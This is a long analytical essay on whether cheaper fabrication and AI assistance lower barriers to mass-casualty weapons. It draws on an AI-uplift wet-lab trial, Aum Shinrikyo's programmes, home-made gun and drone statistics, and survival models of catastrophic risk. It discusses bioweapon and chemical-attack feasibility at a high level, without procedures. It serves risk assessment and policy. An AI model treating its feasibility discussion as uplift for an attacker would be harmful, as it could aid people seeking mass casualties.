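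Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial can't show that AI made no difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. After seeing the results, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that people with AI help were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI help also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

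Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed. They misjudged both how hard the work was and how much AI would help. But the trial doesn't fully support the tacit-knowledge view either. Growing cells is a classic example of a skill that people learn from a mentor, but 55 per cent of the internet group managed it without one. Most people failed the later tasks, partly because the AI models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and reagents to use.

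Although it was not designed to study fabricators, the trial is also relevant to them because every participant had free use of a fully equipped laboratory and its stock of materials, much as if a machine had already removed those two barriers. After up to 156 hours of work, 94 per cent had not completed the core tasks, so equipment and materials alone are evidently not enough for most beginners. However, nine people did succeed, and a real attacker could take longer, hire an expert or work in a team. But the attacker would also have more to do, because the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some tasks and did not require anyone to combine them into one continuous process.

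*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviewed this and other studies and judged that physical work remains a substantial barrier. AI has helped much more with work on a computer. In one 2026 study, novices with AI help were about four times as accurate on such tasks as novices with only the internet. The review also reports a dissenting analysis, according to which researchers overrate tacit knowledge and current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from purchased DNA. The user would still have to do the physical work, so this doesn't overturn the trial's result. But the trial's AI models are now more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with newer ones.

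A robotic laboratory would threaten the skill barrier more directly than a machine that supplies equipment, because it would do the manual work itself. Chan and colleagues describe a two-armed robot that grew cells about as well as people do. Such a robot relies on skill that its builders have already put into its software and hardware. That works for routine procedures, but the Soviet and American scientists spent years learning procedures that civilian laboratories never used, and suppliers of civilian robots have no reason to automate them.

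### What stopped Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to hasten the end of the world. This makes it about as close to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual as any organisation on record, although its members expected to survive. By 1995 it had about 10,000 followers in Japan, and it spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig led a study, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), that reconstructed the cult's weapons programmes from interviews and correspondence with former leaders.

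The cult's biological attacks are not known to have harmed anyone. The head of the programme had trained as a virologist, but the cult chose to work with bacteria, with which he had no hands-on experience. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek, who had worked on the early stages of the Danzig study, concluded that the cult most likely never had a dangerous strain. If it had obtained one, it would probably have struggled to grow it, exposed its own members to it, and failed to spread it effectively. Bleek regards delivery as a serious second hurdle that popular accounts of bioterrorism often overlook.

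The cult had more success with chemical weapons. It made the nerve agent sarin and released it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), published by CNAS, the think tank that also published the Danzig study. Danzig thought this was because a properly trained person can follow a chemical recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes skill learned through practice. The cult could also buy the necessary equipment and materials on the open market.

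Thirteen of the deaths followed the Tokyo attack, which also injured more than 5,500 people, as Zanders reported in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The toll was terrible, but it was a tiny fraction of Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity. A chemical agent doesn't multiply after its release, so the harm depends on how much the attacker makes and how many people it reaches. A fabricator with a short doubling time could remove the limit on quantity. It could also help with delivery by making vehicles or drones, but it couldn't control the weather, which carried the agent away from the target in some of the cult's attempts.

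Secrecy hampered the cult even though the police pursuit was, according to CNAS, "remarkably lax". Its leaders avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria, apparently because they feared someone could trace an order. When police arrested three of them in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. Secrecy also makes skill harder to acquire. Ouagrham-Gormley, in an article also titled *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that covert programmes suffer more from poor organisation because hiding the work restricts how knowledge spreads. A fabricator would reduce the number of purchases that could expose a group. It wouldn't help the group recruit specialists unnoticed, or stop managers from lying to their leader about progress, as the cult's managers did.

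One eccentric group's failures can't establish how hard such weapons are to produce, and Bleek attributes them as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior politicians and scholars predicted after the Tokyo attack that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. Ten years passed without an attack on the scale they feared. This is some evidence that the barriers are high, though it may also mean that very few groups were trying.

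### Multiplying the barriers

Suppose an attack takes five steps and a group has a 0.3 chance of getting past each one. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing all five is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024, or 0.24 per cent.

Now give the group a machine that raises its chance on two of the steps to 0.9:

0.9² × 0.3³ ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 per cent.

The group is nine times as likely to succeed, but it still fails about 98 times in 100. Even if the machine made those two steps certain, the group's overall chance of success would be only 2.7 per cent. That chance can never exceed the chance of completing the hardest remaining step, so if the machine made four of the five steps certain, the group would still fail seven times in ten.

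In *The Atomic Terrorist*, the political scientist John Mueller (2008) listed the barriers a terrorist group would face, including obtaining highly enriched uranium, recruiting specialists and keeping the project secret. He treated these barriers as independent and concluded that the chance of success was extremely small. Experts' estimates of the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack in a given year have ranged from one in three billion to more than one in two. Different assumptions about independence probably explain some of that gap.

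In the trial by Hong and colleagues, about 55 per cent of the internet group completed the cell-growing task, 18 per cent the DNA-assembly task and 12 per cent the virus-production task. If success at each task were independent, about 1.2 per cent would have completed all three, but 6.6 per cent did. Part of the reason is that the trial required people to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt virus production. Another likely reason is that people who are careful and persistent at one task tend to be so at the next.

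Attackers probably vary in the same way. Suppose one group in ten is competent and has a 0.8 chance at every step, while the other nine have about 0.24. The average chance at each step is still 0.3, but the average chance of completing all five rises from 0.24 per cent to 3.4 per cent, and nearly all of that comes from the competent tenth. The machine that raises two steps to 0.9 for every group lifts the total to 5.2 per cent. This is about one and a half times as high, compared with nine times under independence, although the increase is still about two percentage points. Assuming independence therefore understates the risk and exaggerates the machine's proportional effect.

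A fabricator could also link the steps by making several of them easier at once. If it makes the equipment, the group places fewer suspicious orders and is harder to detect. If it makes replacements cheaply, the group can try again after a failure. With three independent attempts, a 0.3 chance of completing a step rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. An analyst who considered only the barrier the machine was built to remove would miss both effects.

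A group's chance of completing one route to a weapon can't exceed its chance of completing the hardest remaining step, whether or not the steps are independent. But a group that is blocked on one route can try another. Aum Shinrikyo could not get past the skill barrier in biology, so it turned to chemistry.

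## What happened when cheaper general-purpose tools spread?

Home-made guns, mass-produced drones and 3D-printed parts for nuclear programmes partly test whether easier production leads to more harm. In each case, work that once needed a specialised factory moved, or seemed about to move, to cheap machines and parts that almost anyone can buy. The records are best for guns, because police count the ones they seize.

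### Home-made guns

In 2013 an American group published the files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that a hobbyist could print. It was a poor weapon that held a single shot, but later designs are much better. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), written to support a new law on gun trafficking, cites German research which found that people with no prior knowledge could make a reliable gun by following published instructions. If illegal guns were scarce mainly because people lacked the skill to make them, printed guns should be common by now. Biology is still very different. Most of the beginners in the trial by Hong and colleagues failed even with a full laboratory.

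Printed guns are still rare in Europe. The German researchers identified 23 seizures of them in Germany between 2020 and 2024. Four EU countries told the European Commission they had found 227 printed guns or essential parts between 2020 and 2022, about two-thirds of them in Finland. By comparison, 16 member states seized more than 52,000 illegal firearms of all kinds in 2021 alone. The Commission concluded that criminals don't yet seem to regard printed guns as a viable and reliable alternative, though it expects the guns to become cheaper and better. Many European criminals don't need to print guns because they can already buy smuggled ones, mostly from the Western Balkans.

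The United States had a much larger rise in home-made guns, but printers caused little of it. *Privately Made Firearms*, a report by the federal firearms agency ATF, counts suspected home-made guns that police recovered and submitted for tracing. The number rose from 1,629 in 2017 to 27,490 in 2023, partly because police got better at recognising them, and totalled about 92,700 over the seven years. According to NCJA, an American criminal-justice association, the vast majority came from kits of nearly finished parts. The law did not treat the kits as firearms, so buyers could avoid a background check.

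In August 2022 a federal rule brought most kits under the same requirements as finished guns, including serial numbers and background checks. The gun-violence news site The Trace (2025) pointed out that the number of home-made guns police recovered rose by less than 1 per cent in 2023, the smallest increase in the series. However, ATF's total also includes conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire like a machine gun, so the last column below subtracts them.

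| Year | All suspected home-made items traced | Conversion devices | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

On these figures, the number of home-made guns fell by about a tenth in 2023 while the number of conversion devices doubled. The subtraction is rough, because a separate ATF breakdown by weapon type gives a lower count of the devices. The shift matters because a conversion device only works in a gun, which usually comes from a factory, so printing one makes an ordinary weapon more dangerous but doesn't replace it. The European Commission lists these devices among the parts that people now print, though ATF doesn't say how many of the ones it traced were printed.

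Local results after the new rules were mixed. The Trace (2024) found that recoveries of home-made guns in California fell by more than 23 per cent between 2021 and 2023, far faster than recoveries of other crime guns. The Chicago Tribune (2025) reported that recoveries in Chicago stayed at about 400 a year despite a state law passed in 2022. New York police seized 10 home-made guns in 2020 and 293 in 2025. Kriegstein (2026) reported in *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* that they had seized 199 in 2026 by 10 August, well below the 304 for the same period of 2024. Home-made guns were about 6 per cent of all the guns New York police had seized in 2026.

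Where the rules worked, it was probably because kits have sellers. A company with a website and a warehouse is easy to sue, and lawsuits and state bans put the leading kit maker out of business in 2024. Printed guns have no equivalent seller, and New York police told Kriegstein that they were still finding more of them. TRT World's *Untraceable 3D-printed weapons may soon surpass 'ghost guns' on US streets* reports figures that the campaign group Everytown collected from about two dozen American police departments. The departments recovered just over 30 printed guns in 2020 and more than 300 in 2024. New Zealand police seized two in 2022 and 87 in 2025, according to the Otago Daily Times' *'Definite increase'*, but the 87 were only 1.3 per cent of the guns seized that year. Some prosecutors have now asked printer makers to block gun parts.

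### Replacement or addition?

A home-made gun gives most American criminals little advantage, because ordinary guns are easy to get. ATF's *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms* reports that thieves stole more than a million guns from Americans between 2017 and 2021. Over the same five years, ATF traced about 38,000 suspected home-made guns. The comparison is loose, because police don't trace every gun they recover and the guns they do trace are not a random sample. Still, theft alone supplied many times more guns than home workshops are known to have supplied.

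These tools help people more when gun shops are required to refuse them. Among people with home-made guns whose ages ATF knew, 39 per cent were under 25 in 2022 and 2023, up from 33 per cent in the previous five years. About 2,400 of them were 17 or younger. A convicted felon in Wisconsin was printing guns in his basement and trading them for drugs. One of his pistols was the first working printed gun seized in the US that a standard airport metal detector failed to detect.

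ATF linked the guns it traced over the seven years to about 1,700 homicide-related offences, including attempts, and about 4,100 other violent crimes. This harm is serious, but not all of it is additional, because many of the offenders could have found another gun. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many would have. The fall in California doesn't help much, because it shows that fewer offenders had home-made guns but not what the others carried instead.

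Extremists have shown more interest in printed guns than ordinary criminals have. According to the European Commission, Europol, the EU's police agency, believes extremist circles see the guns as a symbol of defiance against the state. In 2019, according to BOL News' *Europol sounds alarm over 3D-printed weapons*, an attacker with a homemade weapon killed two people in the German city of Halle. He had planned to attack a synagogue full of worshippers but couldn't get through its locked door. In Myanmar, some of the groups that took up arms after the 2021 coup printed guns because they had few others, and generally preferred captured or bought rifles when they could get them. Insurgents seem to use printed guns mainly to start fighting before they can get better weapons.

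### Drones by the million

Cheap drones have done far more damage than home-made guns, and states have produced most of these drones. The typical weapon of the war in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers into a target using video from its camera. Ukraine's security council, quoted in *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026), said these drones appeared at the front in 2023 because the army was short of artillery shells. In early 2026 the council said that more than 160 Ukrainian companies, some of them small teams, could together make more than 8 million a year. It attributed about 60 per cent of Russian losses to FPV drones.

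Ukraine makes fewer drones than it has the capacity to make. Independent analysts quoted in TechRadar's *L'Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* estimate that it made about 4 million aerial and naval drones in 2025 and could make 5 or 6 million in 2026. Money is one limit. In 24 Канал's *Украина планирует произвести 7 миллионов дронов в 2026 году* (2026), a Ukrainian major said industry could build the 7 million drones planned for the year, but it was unclear whether the government could pay for them. Deliveries have still grown quickly. The defence ministry received almost 3.7 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026).

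Figures for Russia vary more. According to Világgazdaság's *Rémületes hírt közölt Oroszország* (2026), a deputy prime minister claimed in June 2026 that Russian manufacturers could make more than 15,000 FPV drones a day, 30 times as many as three years earlier. That would be about 5.5 million a year. Ukrainian intelligence puts Russia's total at 1.2 to 1.8 million drones, according to TechRadar. Each government has reason to skew its figure, but even the lowest is more than 3,000 drones a day.

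Press reports usually put the price of a Ukrainian FPV drone at a few hundred dollars. The United States plans to spend $1.1 billion on just under 200,000 similar drones by February 2027, according to Forsal.pl's *Zbudują 7 mln dronów w rok. Ukraina rzuca wyzwanie Amerykanom* (2026), which works out at about $5,500 each. The American drones may be better, but part of the difference is probably the cost of starting from nothing. A design file would have supplied only a small part of what the programme needed, because it also needed factories and suppliers. Travis Metz, who runs the programme, said it was much harder to go from zero to 200,000 drones than to expand once these existed.

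He also needed motors. Metz admitted that the vast majority of the drones the US had bought earlier probably contained Chinese motors, which Pentagon rules now forbid. Ukraine's security council says Ukrainian firms have learned to make components domestically. But drone assembly spreads much more easily than motor and battery manufacturing, and a country that can only assemble drones still depends on its parts suppliers.

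The harm per drone is small. A Ukrainian minister claimed that drones had hit more than 800,000 verified Russian targets in 2026 and helped to kill or seriously wound about 167,000 soldiers. Such claims are hard to verify, according to TechRadar's *L'Ukraine veut produire jusqu'à 20 millions de drones*. If the figures are right, there was about one serious casualty for every five targets hit, not counting the drones that missed. Soldiers also adapted to the drones. Russian assault groups once had dozens of members but now often have only a few, according to a Ukrainian serviceman quoted in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026).

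Most of the gain therefore went to states that could pay for millions of drones and train people to fly them. Ukraine may have gained more than Russia, the stronger state, because it used drones in place of shells it couldn't get. Armed groups gained something too. Islamic State dropped small explosives from hobby drones in Iraq a decade ago, and Mexican cartels have used similar methods. There seem to be no reliable counts of these groups' drones. Individuals appear to have gained least. Shops have sold capable drones for more than ten years, yet no lone attacker is publicly known to have killed a large number of people with them. One small drone can't carry much, and an attack with hundreds would need many pilots or very good software.

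### Printed parts for a nuclear programme

Volpe and Kroenig (2015), in *3-D Printing the Bomb*, warned that 3D printing could make it easier for states to build nuclear weapons and harder for other countries to detect and stop them. A state could receive the file for a sensitive part over the internet and print the part at home, leaving no shipment for customs officers to find. The concern at the launch event, advertised in the Carnegie Endowment's *3-D Printing the Bomb* (2015), was that a "cascade" of states would acquire the bomb unless the US led an international effort to prevent it.

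Critics thought the alarm was overdone. Nelson replied within weeks in *The Truth About 3-D Printing and Nuclear Proliferation* (2015), although she agreed that the technology was changing proliferation. The most concrete objection appeared on the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt's PRIF Blog, which argued that nobody can print the core of a nuclear weapon, with its fissile material and explosives, or a whole enrichment centrifuge. The blog still recommended watching the technology carefully. Fey, a researcher at the institute, wanted governments, industry and academics to treat the subject more urgently.

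This objection is stronger against the idea of a printed bomb than against Volpe and Kroenig's concern, which was about parts. A state that printed even a few of the hardest parts would have fewer suspicious purchases to hide. But it would still face the other barriers to a bomb, and it would have to know whether a printed part was good enough, which is difficult when the part spins very fast and a small flaw can destroy it. A state with engineers who can test such a part may already be able to make it by other means. If so, printing helps most with secrecy and does much less for a country starting from nothing.

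Eleven years later, no state is publicly known to have obtained a nuclear weapon because of 3D printing. New nuclear states are rare anyway, so this is only weak evidence that printing has had no effect. Between 1965 and 2014, three countries carried out a first nuclear test: India, Pakistan and North Korea. At that rate, the expected number of first tests in 11 years is 3 × 11/50 = 0.66. If such tests occur at random, the chance of none is e^(−0.66), or about 52 per cent. If printing had doubled the rate, the chance of none would still be about 27 per cent. If it had multiplied the rate by ten, which is closer to a cascade, the chance would be about one in 700.

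The record is therefore strong evidence against a rapid cascade but only weak evidence against a modest effect. Even the evidence against a cascade calls for some caution, because a bomb programme can take more than a decade, and a state that began printing parts in 2020 might not yet have a weapon to test.

Missiles may be easier to print, since commercial rocket companies already print engine parts. But those companies employ experienced engineers and test their engines repeatedly. A state that copied these companies would still need guidance systems and fuel, and other countries can usually see its test flights.

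### Speed, numbers and bought parts

The count of home-made American guns doubled about every 15 months between 2017 and 2022. Everytown's count of 3D-printed guns grew at a similar rate. If the official claim is right, Russian drone capacity doubled about every seven months while a wartime government paid for it. None of these machines copied itself, so growth depended on new buyers, new factories and more money.

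The American rule on gun kits took effect about four doublings after 2017. People died because of the delay, but it did not put civilization at risk, because each additional home-made gun can kill only a limited number of people. At the doubling time given in *Nanosystems*, a nanofactory would double four times in about 11 hours. A government that waited for the harm to appear in its statistics before writing a rule would be far too late.

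The gun figures also give a rough idea of how many people will break the law with a new tool that is cheap and useful to them, which in the US was at least tens of thousands a year. If 27,000 people a year misused some future fabricator, and one in a thousand of them wanted to kill on a huge scale, there would be 27 attempts a year. At one in ten million, there would be one attempt in about 370 years. Gun seizures can't show which rate is closer to the truth, because people want guns for robbery, protection and status, and a weapon that might end civilization is no use for any of those.

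All of these technologies also depended on parts or materials that someone had to sell. Home-made guns needed ammunition and kits or other bought parts, drones needed motors and batteries, and a nuclear programme needed uranium. Governments could regulate the sellers and police could trace what they sold, which probably kept the harm lower than the machines alone would have allowed. A fabricator that ran on common feedstocks and made its own motors and metal parts would remove most of those sellers, though not uranium suppliers. The modest harm from printers so far is therefore a poor guide to the harm such a machine could do.

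## Would wider access let individuals or small groups cause a catastrophe?

If people could use a fabricator without buying anything from specialist sellers, more of them would be able to cause a catastrophe. The added danger would depend on how many of those people wanted to cause one and how many separate attacks it would take. Nobody has good figures for either, but simple arithmetic can show where they matter.

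### A bomb that anyone could make

Bostrom used his imaginary bomb of metal, glass and a battery to work out what a government could do about a weapon that anyone can make. He began with Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In this scenario, Szilard would have wanted to keep the easy method secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret further. Even if the US government had banned nuclear physics, some of the expelled students would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the method themselves.

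Secrets that many people share rarely last. If 100 people have a dangerous design file for a fabricator, and each has a 2 per cent chance of publishing it in a given year, the chance that nobody does is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent. The person who publishes it may mean well, thinking that openness will help others find a defence. A leaked file could also do more damage than a leaked principle of physics, because using the file would take less skill than working from the principle.

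A government could try to restrict the materials instead, but glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, people abandon the cities and live under strict surveillance without glass or electricity. In the pessimistic one, society breaks down until nobody can build a bomb any more.

The danger from this bomb is that hundreds of people would each destroy one city, without needing to coordinate. One person still could not destroy civilization with it, because building hundreds of bombs and getting them into hundreds of cities unnoticed would be very hard. The attackers' motives might include hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If 95 per cent of them failed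 or gave up, the remaining 400 could still destroy a city each.

A less destructive weapon can therefore pose as great a threat if it is easier to make. Devastation would take hundreds of successful attacks with bombs that each destroy a city, so the bombs would have to be very easy to make before enough people succeeded. It would take only one successful attack with the biological agent that Bostrom compared with a small nuclear bomb, and he thinks civilization would probably last only a few years once five semi-skilled people could make the agent in a year.

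He also thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be. It might let an average person kill a million people, or everyone alive, and he treats each power of ten in between as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the number needed to cause it falls between the old number and the new one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, and the range from a million to eight billion covers about 3.9. The chance that halving prevents devastation is therefore roughly 0.3/3.9, or 8 per cent.

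### Sotos's formula

John Sotos, an American physician, modelled the case where one attack is enough. Suppose that E people are able to end civilization, and that each has a probability P of doing so in any given year. The chance that one person does not do it in one year is 1 − P. If everyone acts independently, the chance that civilization survives for y years is

S = (1 − P)^(Ey).

Median survival is the time it takes for S to fall to one half. Taking logarithms gives y = ln 0.5 / (E ln(1 − P)). When P is tiny, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P, so

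median survival ≈ 0.693/(EP), or about 0.7/(EP).

If 1,000 people have the ability and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a year, median survival is about 690 years. Sotos also used PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, to estimate that about 180,000 people might have the skills. With that many people, median survival is about 39 years even if each person's yearly chance is only one in ten million.

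He also applied the formula to other planets. The chance of survival halves with every median lifetime, so after 80 median lifetimes only about one civilization in 10^24 would be left. That could explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a galaxy with so many stars shows no sign of other civilizations. Cooper's *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) had already argued, similarly, that every species that reaches space will soon decode its own genetics and die when some individual designs a pathogen to kill everyone.

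According to Sotos, Cooper's figures imply about a thousand releases a year. That seems far too many, because even if ten million people had the means, one in 10,000 would have to carry out a release every year.

### How well the formula holds up

E is the weakest number in the 39-year estimate. Publishing papers in biotechnology takes far less ability than ending civilization would, and the Soviet virologists, who had published papers, still took about five years to learn weapons work.

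Righetti (2025) made a more careful estimate in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the research organisation GovAI. He judged that about 89,000 people could currently engineer a virus capable of causing an epidemic, which is within a factor of about two of Sotos's figure. But most of them would never try, and he gave an attack only about a 20 per cent chance of causing an epidemic. He put the chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic at 0.15 per cent a year. If that rate stayed constant, the median wait would be about 460 years.

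Even then, civilization would probably survive. Righetti's central estimate for such an epidemic is 2.5 million deaths, or about 0.03 per cent of humanity. Reaching the 15 per cent threshold for civilizational devastation would take nearly 500 such epidemics. The assumption that one use is always enough therefore makes an enormous difference, and it looks wrong for viruses that people can make today.

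Righetti's figures are also very uncertain. His 90 per cent range for the yearly chance runs from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent, which puts the median wait anywhere from 50 to 3,500 years. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed his work and gave a similar central figure of 0.1 per cent. Their agreement offers some reassurance, although they were mostly judging the same thin evidence.

The formula also holds E and P constant, which is a strange assumption for a spreading technology. The table shows what happens when they change.

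| Case | Able people (E) | Yearly chance for each (P) | Median survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 1,000 | 1 in a million | 690 years |
| PubMed count | 180,000 | 1 in 10 million | 39 years |
| Small group that doubles every five years | 1,000 at the start | 1 in a million | 33 years |
| Small group whose motives or chances fade | 1,000 | 1 in a million at the start, halving every 50 years | No median: 93 per cent survive indefinitely |

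In the third case, doubling every five years matters far more than the small starting number. In the fourth, the yearly risk falls so fast that it adds up to only about 0.07 over all future time. A civilization can survive a dangerous technology indefinitely if protection keeps improving, so a short median calculated with constant E and P is a poor forecast.

The formula also assumes that people act independently, which is doubtful. Bostrom points out that one attack with a city-destroying bomb would give many other people the idea. A failed attack could therefore raise P for everyone who heard about it, or lower it by prompting a crackdown.

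Sotos claimed that any spread in P, the chance that a person acts, shortens survival. This is true if people differ from one another and the average stays the same. If two people each have a 0.1 chance of acting, the chance that neither does is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If one has a 0.2 chance and the other has none, the average is the same, but the chance that neither acts falls to 0.8. With chances of around one in a million, the difference is too small to matter.

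But the claim fails when the spread comes from uncertainty about a P that everyone shares. Suppose 1,000 people have the ability, and P is known to be one in a million. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37 per cent. Now suppose P is equally likely to be 1.9 in a million or 0.1 in a million, which has the same average. The chance of surviving is 15 per cent in the first case and 90 per cent in the second, for an average of 53 per cent. Survival is more likely under this uncertainty because (1 − P)^n is convex in P, so a fall in P raises the chance of survival by more than an equal rise lowers it.

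Uncertainty about how many people want to end the world raises the estimated chance of long-term survival, but raises the estimate for the next 30 years by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

### Who would want a catastrophe?

Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate humanity. Severe depression, delusion or a private belief system could lead someone to want this. Kallenborn and Ackerman are much less sure that such groups exist, because members usually need to share the motive, and few ideologies call for everyone's death.

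Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three ideologies that might motivate an attempt to wipe out humanity. The first is the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one. Aum Shinrikyo and Heaven's Gate, an American cult whose members killed only themselves, both held versions of this. The second is extreme environmentalism, as in the case of RISE, a group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. The third is strong negative utilitarianism, a moral theory that puts reducing suffering above everything else and might seem to recommend a world with nobody left to suffer. Kallenborn and Ackerman had found no violent group that openly adopted it.

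Bostrom's five-person team is less likely than it sounds because its members must share a motive. If one person in a million is willing to take part in an attack, five people picked at random will all be willing about once in 10^30 attempts. Unlike a lone attacker, such a team can form only if someone recruits it around a shared belief, and recruitment is slow and easy for police to infiltrate.

Lists of people who have expressed such wishes are of limited use for estimating P. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Emile Torres, 2023) collects historical examples of several types of "omnicidal" agent, meaning someone who would kill everyone. The philosopher Simon Knutsson noticed that one such list, which claimed to be comprehensive, left out anyone who had the same wish but kept quiet about it. These lists can also lead to overestimates, because many people who say they would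 end the world would do nothing if they had the chance.

The people most able to cause a global catastrophe today may not want one. *Who shapes global risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that very few groups usually have the power to influence something like a nuclear war. Torres now thinks that research on omnicidal individuals should be combined with Luke Kemp's work on "Agents of Doom", which starts from the question of who would be most responsible if a catastrophe happened. Wider access to fabrication would make individuals more important to global risk without making governments less important.

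No terrorist attack has come close to causing a civilizational catastrophe. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, and Bostrom's threshold is about 400,000 times higher. *The Germy Paradox*, a series of essays on the rarity of biological warfare, argues that nobody has used biological weapons on a large scale, or come close to doing so, since the Second World War. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the ambitions of would-be world destroyers have vastly exceeded their abilities, and that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term. Bioethicists predict catastrophic bioterrorism so often that *The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"* (2017) is devoted to explaining why.

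This record is good evidence that the barriers have held, but much weaker evidence about motive. Most people who might have wanted a catastrophe never had the means to cause one, so nobody knows what they would have done if they had.

Professionals who do have dangerous skills are a better test. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists and killed five people. The FBI concluded that the culprit was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, though some experts still doubt it. In 2015 a co-pilot deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner and killed the other 149 people on board. Training and a good job evidently don't rule out an intention to kill, although neither attacker tried to end civilization.

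Righetti also assumes that skilled people are more likely to try. He expects about 0.3 attempts a year to make a virus for every million people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, 0.03 for every million science and engineering graduates, and 0.01 for every million of the other people in his model. One likely reason is that a biologist who wants to kill would think of using a virus rather than a gun or a truck, as most other people would.

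If he is right, the first people to gain a capability are the most dangerous per head, and each later wave adds less risk. In one of his scenarios, future AI systems coach people through the laboratory work and the planning of an attack. The number of people who could engineer a virus rises 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, to 1 per cent. Part of that increase comes from his doubling the rate of attempts among people without doctorates. More people think of a method once they can use it, so wider access can raise P as well as E.

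Accidents require no motive. Martin Rees, a British astronomer whom Kallenborn and Ackerman quote, warned that with millions of independent fingers on a doomsday button, one person's error could be enough. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), Torres argued that error could become a greater threat than terror once access was wide. If 500 people each had a 1 per cent chance of a fatal error in a decade, the chance that none of them made one would be 0.99^500, or less than 1 per cent. Error matters most for technologies that can do great harm during ordinary use, such as a laboratory that works with viruses, and less for a bomb built to destroy a city, which has no ordinary use.

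### Hanson's missing trend

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post named after Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that small groups were becoming more destructive. He had seen no data series showing that guns, bombs, germs, planes or computer hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, though people often claim they do.

The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 200 or even 2,000 years earlier. This is hard to check, because nobody kept count of lone killers in ancient Rome, but it is not absurd. An arsonist could probably have killed hundreds of people in a crowded building then too.

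Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, plotted an index of weapon lethality through history. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But when he divided lethality by cost, nuclear weapons scored about the same as the AK-47 rifle. The heavier weapons also needed large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

One reader replied to Hanson that thieves don't pay for what they steal, and claimed that large numbers of nuclear weapons were left completely unguarded in eastern Europe after the Soviet Union collapsed. That claim is exaggerated, and no group is known to have stolen a nuclear weapon, but a small group's power does depend on what it can steal as well as what it can afford. Theft would matter more with fabricators, because a stolen design file costs almost nothing to copy and its owner may not notice the theft.

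Security technologist Bruce Schneier is more pessimistic in *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox*. He thinks complexity makes attacks easier and defence harder, and that technology is making society's short-term ups and downs more severe. This is a reason to expect a trend, but it is not the data Hanson asked for.

The lack of a trend is strong evidence against the claim that each new technology makes individuals a little more dangerous. It is weaker evidence against a Type-1 vulnerability, because a single unusual discovery could create one. For example, data on explosives up to 1944 would not have shown that an atomic bomb was coming.

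Sandberg's explanation is also less comforting than his graph. If small actors have stayed weak because the most destructive weapons need large teams and budgets, they will stay weak only while that remains true, and a general-purpose fabricator would remove both requirements.

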